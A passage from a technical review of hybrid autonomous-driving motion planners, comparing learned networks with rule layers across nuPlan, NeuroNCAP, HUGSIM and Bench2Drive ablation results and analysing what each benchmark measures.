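But guidance only makes trajectories that break the rules less likely, and doesn't exclude them. In the ideal case the sampler draws from a distribution proportional to $q(x)\,e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$, so an energy of 3 makes a trajectory about 20 times less likely relative to one with zero energy. Energy functions can also conflict or leave something out. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, collision guidance alone made the car drive off the road to avoid a vehicle coming up from behind, and adding an energy function for the drivable area kept it on the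 road. Hand-written costs in general cover only what someone thought to include. Every rule must also be differentiable, which is easier to achieve for distances and speeds than for right of way.

Their evidence for guidance consists of individual cases like this one, and they say they chose the energy functions to show that the method works, not to get the best results. Diffusion Planner is a hybrid planner when guidance is on, because hand-written code adjusts the proposal at run time, and it is purely learned when guidance is off and there is no refinement module. Readers can't tell from the name alone which version produced a given result.

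### Rules first, network second

PDM-Hybrid reverses the usual order. PDM-Closed plans first, and a network then corrects the result. The final position at time $t$ is

$$w^t_{\text{Hybrid}} = w^t_{\text{Closed}} + \mathbb{1}_{[t > C]}\;\varphi^t(w_{\text{Closed}}, c, h)$$

where $w^t_{\text{Closed}}$ is PDM-Closed's planned position, $c$ is the centre line, $h$ is the car's recent motion and $\varphi$ is the network's correction. The bracketed term is 1 when $t$ is greater than $C$ and 0 otherwise. Dauner and colleagues set $C$ to 2 seconds, so the first 2 seconds of the plan are pure PDM-Closed and the network only changes the rest.

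The reason is that the 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores. The open-loop score covers all 8 seconds of the plan, and PDM-Closed does badly on it. In closed loop, nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds. PDM-Hybrid can therefore match the human driver after the first 2 seconds, where the plan affects only the open-loop score, and leave the part that steers the car unchanged. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole plan instead, the reactive closed-loop score dropped from 92 to 58.

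"Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning" states that PDM-Hybrid carries out the same manoeuvres as PDM-Closed. Although PDM-Hybrid won the challenge as a hybrid, it doesn't meet the definition used here, because the trajectory that the car drives doesn't depend on the network. On the road it would be a purely rule-based planner with a learned forecast of its own later movements attached. Listing its closed-loop score under "hybrid" therefore attributes to the combination a result that the rules achieved alone.

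## Experiments that add or remove the rule layer

The obvious way to measure what a rule layer contributes is to run a planner with and without it on the same scenarios. nuPlan makes this easy, and many papers on hybrid planners include such a comparison. In most of these comparisons, the rule layer raises the closed-loop score. The size of the gain depends on the network, the simulated traffic and what the experimenters removed.

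### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

Motional ran the first nuPlan planning challenge in 2023. It counted 50 teams from 11 countries, though the winners, Dauner and colleagues, mention 25 teams. The challenge ranked planners by the average of their open-loop score and two closed-loop scores.

| Planner | Reactive | Non-reactive | Open loop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid, early version (first place) | 93 | 93 | 83 | 90 |
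| hoplan (second place) | 89 | 88 | 85 | 87 |
| pegasus_multi_path (third place) | 82 | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| UrbanDriver (organisers' baseline) | 68 | 70 | 86 | 75 |
| IDM (organisers' baseline) | 72 | 75 | 29 | 59 |

All the leading teams combined a network with rules. The second-placed team's network produced a heatmap of where the car was likely to be at each moment, and a solver turned this into a trajectory using a map of likely collisions. The third-placed team planned less often than nuPlan allows, which gives errors fewer chances to build up, but replanned early if a collision detector triggered it. Motional concluded that hybrid methods were the most effective strategy so far and that purely learned planners could not yet compete for the top places.

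The winning entry is weak evidence for that conclusion, because PDM-Hybrid's network has no effect on where the car goes. On Val14, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid both scored 92 in reactive and 93 in non-reactive simulation, but in open loop PDM-Closed scored 42 and PDM-Hybrid scored 84. PDM-Hybrid's scores average 90. An entry with PDM-Closed's scores would have averaged about 76, roughly level with UrbanDriver and well behind third place. The network therefore decided the contest through the open-loop score alone. In a workshop version of their paper, Dauner and colleagues state that the learned component brings no added benefit in closed loop.

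They also varied the point in the plan at which the network's corrections begin. Starting at 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds gave the same reactive score, but the open-loop score fell to 72 at 3 seconds. Starting at zero lowered the reactive score to 58 but gave the best open-loop score of the four settings, 87. PDM-Open, a very similar network that has no rule-based plan to start from, scored 54 in reactive mode, so the rule-based plan added only about four points once the network could overwrite it.

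This doesn't prove that networks can't improve a rule-based plan, since this one was small and had no direct information about other road users.

### The same network with and without rules

Later hybrids let the network affect the driving, which makes it possible to measure what the rules add to it. GameFormer, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner all have published scores in both forms. So does FlowDrive, which Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, describe. FlowDrive's network is a close relative of a diffusion model. It learns a velocity field that carries random noise to a finished trajectory in eight steps. The plain version is purely learned. The hybrid version, FlowDrive*, adds four things:

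1. It generates 30 trajectories instead of one. Halfway through the eight steps, it pushes each one sideways by a different amount, with the largest push at the far end of the trajectory.
2. The network completes the remaining steps, which gives it a chance to fit the shifted trajectory to the road and traffic.
3. Hand-written code smooths the results and enforces the speed limit, because human drivers often speed and the network copies them.
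4. PDM-Closed's scoring formula picks the best of the 30.

The table gives each planner's score without its rule layer, then with it, and the gain in brackets. Most of the figures come from a compilation by Wang and colleagues. For Diffusion Planner, the table uses the 82.80 published by its developers, Zheng and colleagues, instead of the 82.38 listed by Wang and colleagues.

| Planner | Val14 non-reactive | Val14 reactive | Test14-hard non-reactive | Test14-hard reactive |
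|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 13.32 → 79.94 (+66.6) | 8.69 → 79.78 (+71.1) | 7.08 → 68.70 (+61.6) | 6.69 → 67.05 (+60.4) |
| PLUTO | 88.89 → 92.88 (+4.0) | 78.11 → 89.88 (+11.8) | 70.03 → 80.08 (+10.1) | 59.74 → 76.88 (+17.1) |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 → 94.26 (+4.4) | 82.80 → 92.90 (+10.1) | 75.99 → 78.87 (+2.9) | 69.22 → 82.00 (+12.8) |
| FlowDrive | 91.21 → 94.81 (+3.6) | 85.37 → 92.96 (+7.6) | 77.86 → 81.86 (+4.0) | 73.09 → 81.96 (+8.9) |
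| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |

Some tables give PLUTO's Val14 reactive score as 76.88, which is its Test14-hard score in the wrong column. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran PLUTO in *Sequence of Expert* and got 89.77 with rules and 78.01 without, close to the figures above. Cheng and colleagues, who built PLUTO, report 92.06 and 80.01, but on 1,090 scenarios instead of 1,118, because they dropped some that start in a failed state in reactive mode. If the 28 missing scenarios all scored zero, 92.06 would fall to 89.75. That may not fully explain the gap, since PDM-Closed's score differs by only half as much between the two versions of the test. The rules add about 12 points in both versions.

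For every planner except GameFormer, the rules add far more to the score when the traffic is reactive. On Val14 the gain is three times as large for PLUTO and more than twice as large for Diffusion Planner. The networks do much worse when the other cars react instead of following the recording. Without rules, PLUTO loses 10.8 points between non-reactive and reactive mode, Diffusion Planner loses 7.1 and FlowDrive loses 5.8. PDM-Closed loses 0.7. With rules, the three hybrids lose between 1.4 and 3 points, so much of the rule layer's gain in reactive mode comes from recovering this loss.

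Wang and colleagues found a likely cause when they tested FlowDrive at different stages of training. Its non-reactive score rose until about the 120th pass through the training data and then levelled off, while its reactive score peaked between the 60th and 80th pass and then declined. They suggest that the network memorises how the recorded cars behave, which helps only while those cars replay the recording. The IDM traffic may also favour the rule layers.

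The rules also add less as the networks improve. In Val14's reactive mode, PLUTO scores 78 without rules and gains 11.8 points with them, Diffusion Planner scores 83 and gains 10.1, and FlowDrive scores 85 and gains 7.6. Wang and colleagues raised FlowDrive's reactive score by 3.5 points through a change in training alone. They sorted the recorded trajectories into 20 groups by shape and showed the network rare shapes more often.

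These scores largely hide crashes, but Cheng and colleagues published separate collision results for PLUTO in non-reactive mode. Without rules, PLUTO lost 3.8% of the available collision points, equivalent to about 42 crashes in 1,090 scenarios. With rules it lost 1.7%, or about 19 crashes. They also attached PLUTO's rule layer to PlanTF, an earlier network of theirs, and its crashes fell from 64 to 32 by the same conversion. The rule layer roughly halved crashes for both networks and increased their progress by 3 to 4 points, so the cars did not become safer by driving more timidly. However, PLUTO's comfort score fell from 96 to 92.

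### What removing the rules measures

The GameFormer result is striking but not very informative, because GameFormer's network was designed to feed an optimizer, not to drive alone. Zheng and colleagues got its score without rules by training it with the official code and skipping the refinement step. They also list a score of 8.80 on non-reactive Val14 for Sun and colleagues' 800-million-parameter network without its refinement module. Such results show that the design depends on its rules, but they are weak evidence of how well a network could drive if trained to do so alone.

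PLUTO allows a cleaner comparison because its rule layer mainly selects among proposals that the network has already produced. The Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive experiments change more than the rules. Diffusion Planner's network samples less randomly when the rules are on, at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.5. FlowDrive* has 30 trajectories to choose from, while plain FlowDrive has one.

It also matters which part the experimenters remove. Let $f(N,R)$ be the score of network $N$ with rules $R$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for a missing part. There are two differences to compute:

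$$\Delta_{\text{rules}} = f(N,R) - f(N,\varnothing), \qquad \Delta_{\text{network}} = f(N,R) - f(\varnothing,R)$$

On Val14's reactive mode, adding the rules to Diffusion Planner's network raises its score by 10.1 points. Adding the network to the rules, with PDM-Closed standing in for the rules alone, raises the score by only 0.8 points. For PLUTO the second figure is −2.2, so PDM-Closed alone did better than the hybrid on this test. PDM-Closed is not exactly what remains when the network is removed from these planners, but it uses nearly the same scoring. These differences measure how much the score changes when one part is removed, not each part's share of the result. A part can look unimportant because the other one compensates for its absence.

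The network matters more on Test14-hard, where Diffusion Planner with rules beats PDM-Closed by 6.8 points in reactive mode and 13.8 in non-reactive mode. But that test set was selected for scenarios where PDM-Closed fails, so almost any competent planner that fails in different scenarios will compare well with it.

Small differences in score also need some caution. Li and colleagues trained PLUTO's network four times, changing only the random seed. Without rules, the four versions scored 89.33, 89.43, 89.80 and 90.26 on Val14's non-reactive mode, a spread of almost one point. They had also picked each version's best checkpoint using Val14 itself, which they describe as common practice and a form of data leakage. The gains from rules in the table are several times larger than this spread, but the 0.8-point gap between Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed is smaller than it.

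Li and colleagues' main experiment recovered some of the lost points without rules. They alternated between two of these networks, with one planning on even time steps and the other on odd ones, so that neither could build up its own errors for long. This raised the score of PLUTO's network by 2.2 points in non-reactive mode and 3.8 points in reactive mode, which are about half and a third of what the rule layer adds in those modes.

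A planner can also score highly without rules. GIGAFLOW, a purely learned planner that practised by driving against copies of itself in simulation and used no human driving data, scored 93.8 on Val14's reactive mode, higher than PDM-Closed or FlowDrive*. This result suggests that the large gains in the table partly reflect the weaknesses of networks that learn by imitation. GIGAFLOW's code isn't public, so outsiders can't test whether a rule layer would improve it.

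All of these experiments measure the effect of a component inside one simulator. The comparison is well controlled, since every version faces the same scenes. But because the experiments use ground-truth perception, they can't show whether the rules would still help if perception from a live camera produced a phantom pedestrian or missed a real one. The rules check the proposals against the same objects that the network receives, so a perception error would affect both.

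### Which part of the rule layer helps

Some experiments alter parts of the rule layer instead of removing all of it. Cheng and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight that PLUTO gives to the network's confidence, on a separate set of up to 280 nuPlan scenarios. They also tested the confidence and the rule score each on its own.

| How PLUTO chooses | Score | Collisions | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
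| Network's confidence only | 91.66 | 97.59 | 96.39 | 91.30 |
| Rule score only | 90.64 | 96.79 | 80.32 | 98.43 |
| Both, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 93.57 | 98.39 | 93.17 | 93.32 |
| Both, $\alpha$ = 0.9 | 93.26 | 98.39 | 98.38 | 90.74 |

The rule score alone did worse than the network alone. It favoured fast, rough driving, with much more progress and much less comfort, and it crashed slightly more often. One plausible reason is that the highest rule score often reflects a forecast error, as in Sharan and colleagues' test with thousands of proposals. The network's confidence would counteract this because it is low for proposals that people rarely drive. However, the best and worst rows differ by only about four crashes, since one crash in a set of this size is worth about 0.4 points. The combined versions score between 93.1 and 93.6 for any $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.9, so the result doesn't depend on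 a precise choice of $\alpha$.

Wang and colleagues instead divided FlowDrive*'s rule layer into candidate generation and scoring. Plain FlowDrive scored 87.28 in Test14's reactive mode. They then gave the planner 30 candidates, either from 30 random starting points or from the sideways pushes described above. A simple scorer used only progress, while a full scorer also used comfort and time to collision.

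| | 30 random candidates | 30 pushed candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scorer | 90.37 | 92.62 |
| Full scorer | 92.37 | 93.96 |

Even the simplest version gained three points. Replacing random candidates with pushed ones added 2.3 points with the simple scorer and 1.6 with the full one. Upgrading the scorer added 2.0 points with random candidates and 1.3 with pushed ones. The two changes seem to matter about equally, and each adds less when the other has already been made. Wang and colleagues conclude that the better candidates matter more than the better scorer, but the difference is only a quarter of a point.

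Adding candidates beyond about 20 doesn't improve scores much. FlowDrive* scored 92.26 on Val14's reactive mode with 10 candidates, 92.92 with 20, 92.96 with 30 and 92.58 with 40. PLUTO shows the same pattern, with nearly identical scores at 20 and 30 proposals and a drop at 40.

### Mosaic

A rule layer usually does two jobs at once: it throws out dangerous trajectories and it picks the best of the remaining ones. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, built a planner that keeps the two jobs apart, which let them switch each one off separately. Mosaic runs two complete planners, FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed, and treats each as a black box that outputs one trajectory. At every time step it does the following:

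1. **Verify.** A shared verifier forecasts the other road users at constant velocity and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds.
2. **Score.** If both trajectories pass, a scoring formula chooses between them. If only one passes, Mosaic drives that one.
3. **Stop.** If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

Mosaic switches off the emergency brakes built into FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed. These work only below 5 m/s and slow the car at 4.05 m/s², nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking. The shared verifier works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard, so a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 6 m, compared with 12 m at 4.05 m/s².

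The scoring formula resembles nuPlan's, but most of its parts vary continuously instead of being pass or fail, so that it can rank two trajectories that would both pass:

$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

- $S_{\text{coll}}$ is 1 minus the largest share of the car's area that overlaps another object in a forecast at-fault collision. For static objects it never drops below 0.5.
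- $S_{\text{driv}}$ is the share of the simulated positions that lie inside the drivable area.
- $S_{\text{dir}}$ is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against the traffic.
- $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. It falls below 1 when the car covers less than 20% of the distance it would cover at its current speed.
- $S_{\text{ttc}}$ is the time to collision, counted up to 3 seconds and divided by 3.
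- $S_{\text{prog}}$ and $S_{\text{comf}}$ reward progress and comfort.

The first three factors rule out an unsafe trajectory only when one of them reaches zero, although Le Large and colleagues describe them as a safety gate that keeps any unsafe trajectory from being selected. Suppose one trajectory is perfect except that it is forecast to clip another car in 3.5 seconds, with an overlap of 10% of its area. It scores 0.90. A second trajectory slows down and avoids all contact but makes only 70% of the progress, and it scores 0.89. The first trajectory is selected despite the forecast collision. In practice the car replans many times before the contact would happen, and the verifier steps in at 2 seconds, so safety at close range depends on the verifier.

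To separate the two jobs, Le Large and colleagues ran six versions on all 1,118 Val14 scenarios in reactive mode. A scenario scores zero if the planner crashes, leaves the road, makes almost no progress or fails another all-or-nothing test.

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Zero-score scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive* as published | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
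| Both planners, no verifier | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared verifier | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Full Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The verifier accounts for the drop in collisions. Removing it from Mosaic raises the count from 16 to 40, and adding it to either planner alone cuts the count from 25 to 17 or 15. Choosing between two planners makes no detectable further difference, since 15, 16 and 17 are too close to tell apart. If crashes were independent chance events, a count of 16 would be consistent with a true average of about 9 to 26. By that standard 40 is clearly different and 25 is borderline, although the comparison is more reliable than this test because every version drove the same scenarios.

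Choosing between planners does reduce other kinds of failure. PDM-Closed with the verifier had 28 zero-score scenarios and only 17 collisions, so at least 11 of its zeros had another cause, such as leaving the road or getting stuck. FlowDrive* with the verifier had at least 8 such zeros, while full Mosaic could have had as few as 1. When one planner is about to get stuck or run off the road, the other often proposes a better trajectory, and the scoring formula can rank it higher.

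The version that combines two planners without a verifier shows how poorly the nuPlan score tracks safety. It crashed 40 times to PDM-Closed's 25, yet it scored 92.82, higher than PDM-Closed as published (92.18). It had only three more zero-score scenarios than PDM-Closed because it had fewer failures of other kinds, and small gains elsewhere more than made up for those three.

The shared version of the verifier works at all speeds, unlike the original brakes, and brakes harder. Le Large and colleagues changed both features together, so the ablation doesn't show which one was responsible for the effect. Braking at 8 m/s² also has milder consequences in nuPlan than on a road. It loses at most the 12.5 comfort points, while hitting another vehicle loses all 100, so an emergency stop raises the expected score whenever the chance of a crash is above about one in eight. The score doesn't account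 for the risks that, on a real road, a false alarm could cause a rear-end crash and a car may not be able to brake this hard in the rain.

Mosaic's step-by-step record also gives some evidence that two different planners do not fail independently. PDM-Closed's trajectory failed verification in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in about 0.002% of steps. They failed together in 0.12% (197 of 166,806 steps), about 70 times as often. Some scenes are hard for any planner, and the same verifier checks both trajectories using the same forecast. Still, in about two thirds of the steps where FlowDrive* failed, PDM-Closed had a trajectory that passed, so a second planner of a different type is a useful backup.

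The PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* trajectories scored the same in 52.6% of steps, in which case Mosaic defaults to FlowDrive*. PDM-Closed scored higher in 28.8% and FlowDrive* in 18.6%. Mosaic beat both planners in 8 of the 14 scenario types and matched the better one in 2. In the other 4 it scored up to 2.4 points below the better one, apparently because it sometimes switched briefly to the weaker planner. One of those four is the lane-change type, where PDM-Closed had the top score of 94.3 although it never changes lanes. Halving or doubling the scoring weights for time to collision and progress changed the overall score by at most 0.33 points.

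This experiment can't isolate the learned model, because FlowDrive* is already a hybrid. It uses PDM-Closed's scoring formula, so both of Mosaic's planners contain similar rules. The experiment compares a hybrid, a rule-based planner and a combination of the two, but it doesn't test the plain network with the verifier. That test would show how much of the rule layer's safety benefit a single collision check can provide. Mosaic's largest gain came on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenes, where it scored 54.1 against 44.1 for FlowDrive*.

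Le Large and colleagues then looked at each of the 16 collisions that remained in the full version:

- Five scenarios start with the car already in a collision, or so close to one that no planner could avoid it.
- Five involve ghost or unstable detections, which nuPlan replays as if they were real objects.
- Four come from the constant-velocity forecast or from noise in the perception data.
- In two, the other road user caused the crash, but nuPlan's geometric rule blamed the tested car.

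They count the first two groups, ten collisions in total, as artefacts of the benchmark that no planner could avoid. If so, the same ten should appear in every row of the table. Without them, the published planners have 15 collisions each, the version without a verifier has 30 and full Mosaic has 6. The verifier then removes 80% of the avoidable collisions, compared with 60% of all collisions. This is an estimate, because the audit covered only the full version and because a car that takes a different path may never meet a given ghost. FlowDrive* with the verifier had 15 collisions in total, so all ten could be among them, with only five others.

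## Replacing or correcting the planner while perception stays the same

The nuPlan experiments used clean, labelled objects, so they don't show whether rules still help when perception makes mistakes. Other researchers have tested this by freezing a trained perception network and changing only the planning.

Most methods that replace or correct the planner while perception stays the same build on UniAD or VAD, two end-to-end models from 2023. These networks take in camera images and output a trajectory, along with intermediate results, such as detected objects and forecasts, that a hand-written planner can use. UniAD adds a last step in which a solver shifts the planned waypoints away from areas where the model predicts other vehicles will be. UniAD as its developers run it is therefore a hybrid planner, while VAD is purely learned.

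### A braking rule on learned detections

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built crash tests for these two models in *NeuroNCAP*. They trained a neural renderer on 14 recorded drives to produce realistic camera images from positions the recording car never took. They then put another vehicle on a collision course, standing in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points, and crashing earns up to 4, depending on how much the car reduced its impact speed.

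For comparison, they wrote a very simple rule that uses the same detections. The car drives at constant speed and brakes if an object is within 2 m to either side of its centre line and less than two seconds ahead. They also ran UniAD without its optimizer and VAD with a similar optimizer added.

| Planner | Average score | Crashes, standing vehicle | Crashes, head-on | Crashes, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
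| UniAD, network only | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with optimizer | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAD, network only | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with optimizer | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule on VAD's detections | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The networks alone usually drove into the standing vehicle, although UniAD had detected it at least 97% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 m. The failure was in the planning, and a rule with one condition prevented most of these collisions. The rule can't steer, so the car still hit every oncoming and crossing vehicle, but it slowed down first. The rule's head-on score on UniAD's detections, 1.80, corresponds to an impact at roughly 55% of the speed without braking.

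A hybrid, VAD with the optimizer, has the best average score. But because the optimizer moves each waypoint separately, it can push some past the far side of an obstacle, and the car then steers into the obstacle and accelerates. The test also favours braking, because the score counts only collisions, so a planner could stop for every false detection without losing points.

### Sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's perception

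*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests complete hand-written planners instead of a braking rule. UniAD still runs in full on every frame, but a hand-written planner's output replaces its final plan. Each planner receives UniAD's detected objects, their forecasts, the predicted road area, the car's own motion and a navigation command (left, right or straight), but no map. Like UniAD, it returns six waypoints covering three seconds, and the same controller follows them.

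Each planner combines a path source, which determines where to drive, with a trajectory method, which determines how fast to drive along the path and how far to depart from it. Look used four path sources:

- The reference line is a curve that follows the predicted road and ignores obstacles.
- A* finds the cheapest route across a grid of half-metre cells.
- Hybrid A* searches over positions and headings, using only arcs that a car can steer, and checks the car's full outline against obstacles.
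- RRT* grows a tree of random points towards the goal, with a minimum turning radius.

The four trajectory methods are also standard:

- A lattice planner generates many smooth candidates with different sideways offsets and end speeds, and picks the cheapest one that avoids a collision.
- An optimizer adjusts the car's steering and acceleration over three seconds. It starts from several initial guesses, which reduces the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum.
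- An s–t search takes the path as given and only plans the timing, meaning the distance that the car should have covered by each moment.
- The dynamic window approach compares the arcs that the car could drive with the speeds and turning rates it can reach in the next half-second.

Look tested all sixteen combinations in HUGSIM (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that reconstructs more than 70 recorded drives as 3D scenes, renders camera images from wherever the tested car goes, and inserts other cars. Some of these stand still or drive normally, while others plan a path to hit the tested car and update it as the car moves. A run ends at the first collision. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed times the average driving quality along the way. Driving quality at each moment is zero during a collision or off the road, and otherwise depends on time to collision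 and comfort. A car that drives perfectly but crashes halfway therefore scores about 50.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over the 436 scenarios. The textbook planners scored as follows:

| Path source | Lattice | Optimizer | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
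| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's, and all sixteen average 33.5, so one chosen at random would on average be only slightly better. The two clear winners both pair the optimizer with a path that a car can steer. The best of sixteen results is always partly luck, but with standard errors of about 1.5 points, luck alone would put the best of sixteen equally good planners less than 3 points ahead. Look also copied its settings from nuScenes, a separate dataset of recorded drives, without tuning them on HUGSIM.

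The standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if the scenarios were independent, when many are variants of the same scene with different traffic. If all variants of a scene carried the same information, the standard errors would be about 2.5 times as large. The best planner's 9.7-point gain would still be nearly three standard errors from zero, but four smaller gains of 3 to 4 points, which Look also counts as significant, would no longer be significant.

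A different planner did best in open-loop testing. On nuScenes, again with UniAD's perception, the lattice planner on the reference line, which scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, came closest to the human drivers' trajectories. Its average error was 0.74 m, compared with 0.87 m for the planner that scored best in HUGSIM and 0.95 m for UniAD's own planner.

### Where the gain comes from

Look broke down the results of the best planner, hybrid A* with the optimizer, by the type of car that HUGSIM inserts.

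| Inserted car | Gain (± standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the tested car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

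The path search treats most standing cars as obstacles, so the path goes around them. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. For an oncoming car, the optimizer compares the vehicle's planned position with the oncoming car's forecast position at each moment, and the vehicle either makes room or waits.

The same method gains nothing against a car that steers at the tested car, because UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate the turn. The outcome then depends on timing. In the largest losses, UniAD's planner drove fast enough that the tested car had already passed when the attacker arrived, while the slower textbook planner left it in the way.

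That raises the possibility that the textbook planner does better elsewhere only because it is more cautious. All runs begin at 1 m/s, and after one second the textbook planner has reached 2.2 m/s, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. Within the first four seconds, UniAD's planner crashes in 125 runs and the textbook planner in 70. Look sorted the scenarios by how much slower the textbook planner was over those four seconds. In the 133 scenarios where it was more than 1.5 m/s slower, it gained 4.0 points. In the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s, it gained 14.6. If caution explained the advantage, the gain should be larger in the scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower.

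This is good evidence but not an experiment, since the speed difference depends on the scene as well as the planner. Forcing both planners to start at the same speed would be a stronger test. Still, the weaker planners' results support Look's interpretation. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The s–t search barely accelerated from the starting speed and had the lowest average score.

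The HUGSIM score also misses some of the textbook planner's faults. It ignores the direction of travel, so using the oncoming lane to pass a parked car isn't penalized. On nuPlan, which does penalize this, the same planner scored well below PDM-Closed. The textbook planner also leaves the route more often in turns, because UniAD's predicted road area often lacks the branch that the car should take. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that failed turns accounted for only 8 to 12% of the points that three other models lost on HUGSIM. It also found four errors in the code that connects UniAD to the simulator, but correcting them didn't measurably change UniAD's score, so they don't explain Look's result.

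### What the swap does and doesn't isolate

UniAD scored 32.0 with its collision optimizer applied, so the experiment compares a hybrid planner with purely rule-based ones, all using learned perception. Zhou and colleagues credit the optimizer with much of UniAD's strength in complex scenes, although it makes the trajectories less smooth. Without it, UniAD would probably have scored lower, widening the gap, as NeuroNCAP's crash rates also suggest. Look's result is evidence that UniAD's particular combination of network and rules is weak. It provides little evidence about hybrid planners with a better rule layer, and Look himself suggests checking learned proposals with an explicit collision test.

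Look also tried to separate perception errors from planning errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner finished the route in 31 of these and hit a car in 131. In the other 20 it hit no car but still failed to finish. Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner, which seems right in that the perception was good enough for another planner to get through. But the two planners share only the perception network. Once the cars take different paths, the network receives different camera images and produces different outputs, and the cars meet the inserted traffic at different moments. In some of the 31 runs, the textbook planner may have avoided a crash only because it arrived later.

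The 131 shared crashes are harder to interpret. Perception may have missed the car, the forecast may have been wrong, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Running both planners on the simulator's true object boxes would help distinguish these causes. If the textbook planner avoided a crash with true boxes but not with UniAD's detections, the detections would be the likely cause. If it crashed either way, the cause would be the forecast, the planner or the scenario. Look didn't run this test and lists it as future work.

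### Correcting the plan instead of replacing it

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned planner and adds two hand-written layers after it. The main tests use VAD with its weights frozen.

The upper layer refines VAD's trajectory by optimizing it over a three-second horizon. The cost function rewards progress along the route and penalizes straying from VAD's plan, getting close to forecast road users, crossing road boundaries and driving roughly. The optimizer starts from eight initial guesses, including braking, accelerating and swerving. A separate test then discards every candidate that comes within 5 cm of another road user's forecast position, and the layer picks the lowest-cost candidate that remains. If none remains, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed.

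The lower layer turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. It also caps the speed, using a forward radar. If the radar detects something at distance $d$ and the gap is closing, the car may drive no faster than

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -aT + \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2a(d - d_{\min})}$$

with a braking rate $a$ of 4 m/s², a reaction time $T$ of 0.4 s and a margin $d_{\min}$ of 2 m. The cap is 10.5 m/s at a distance of 20 m and 6.6 m/s at 10 m. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes fully.

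On all 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the layers raised VAD's driving score from 42.26 to 55.89 and its route completion from 56% to 72%. Collisions fell from 117 to 97. The cars also drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62. That is still about one collision every 180 m, on short routes designed to contain many hazards.

Part of the gain comes from getting the car to move at all. On one route, VAD produced a plan of zero length and stood at the starting point until time ran out, while the corrected version finished. Tests on the first 36 routes show how much depends on this:

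| Version | Driving score | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.57 | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No reward for progress | 53.13 | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| No collision test on candidates | 58.30 | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No lower layer | 61.59 | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

Without the reward for progress, the car crashed far less often but drove more slowly and finished fewer routes. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route. The collision test and the lower layer both seem to reduce crashes, although a difference between 10 and 17 could be chance. Hu and colleagues didn't test the lower layer on VAD's unrefined plan, so it isn't clear how much a radar brake could achieve without the optimizer.

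The collision test uses only the most likely forecast for each road user. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from every forecast with a probability of at least 10%, the share of planning steps with no acceptable candidate rose from 11% to 23%. They kept the looser test, which leaves the car without a plan less often but catches fewer possible crashes. When no candidate is acceptable, the radar is the main protection, because the fallback continues at the current speed without checking for other road users.

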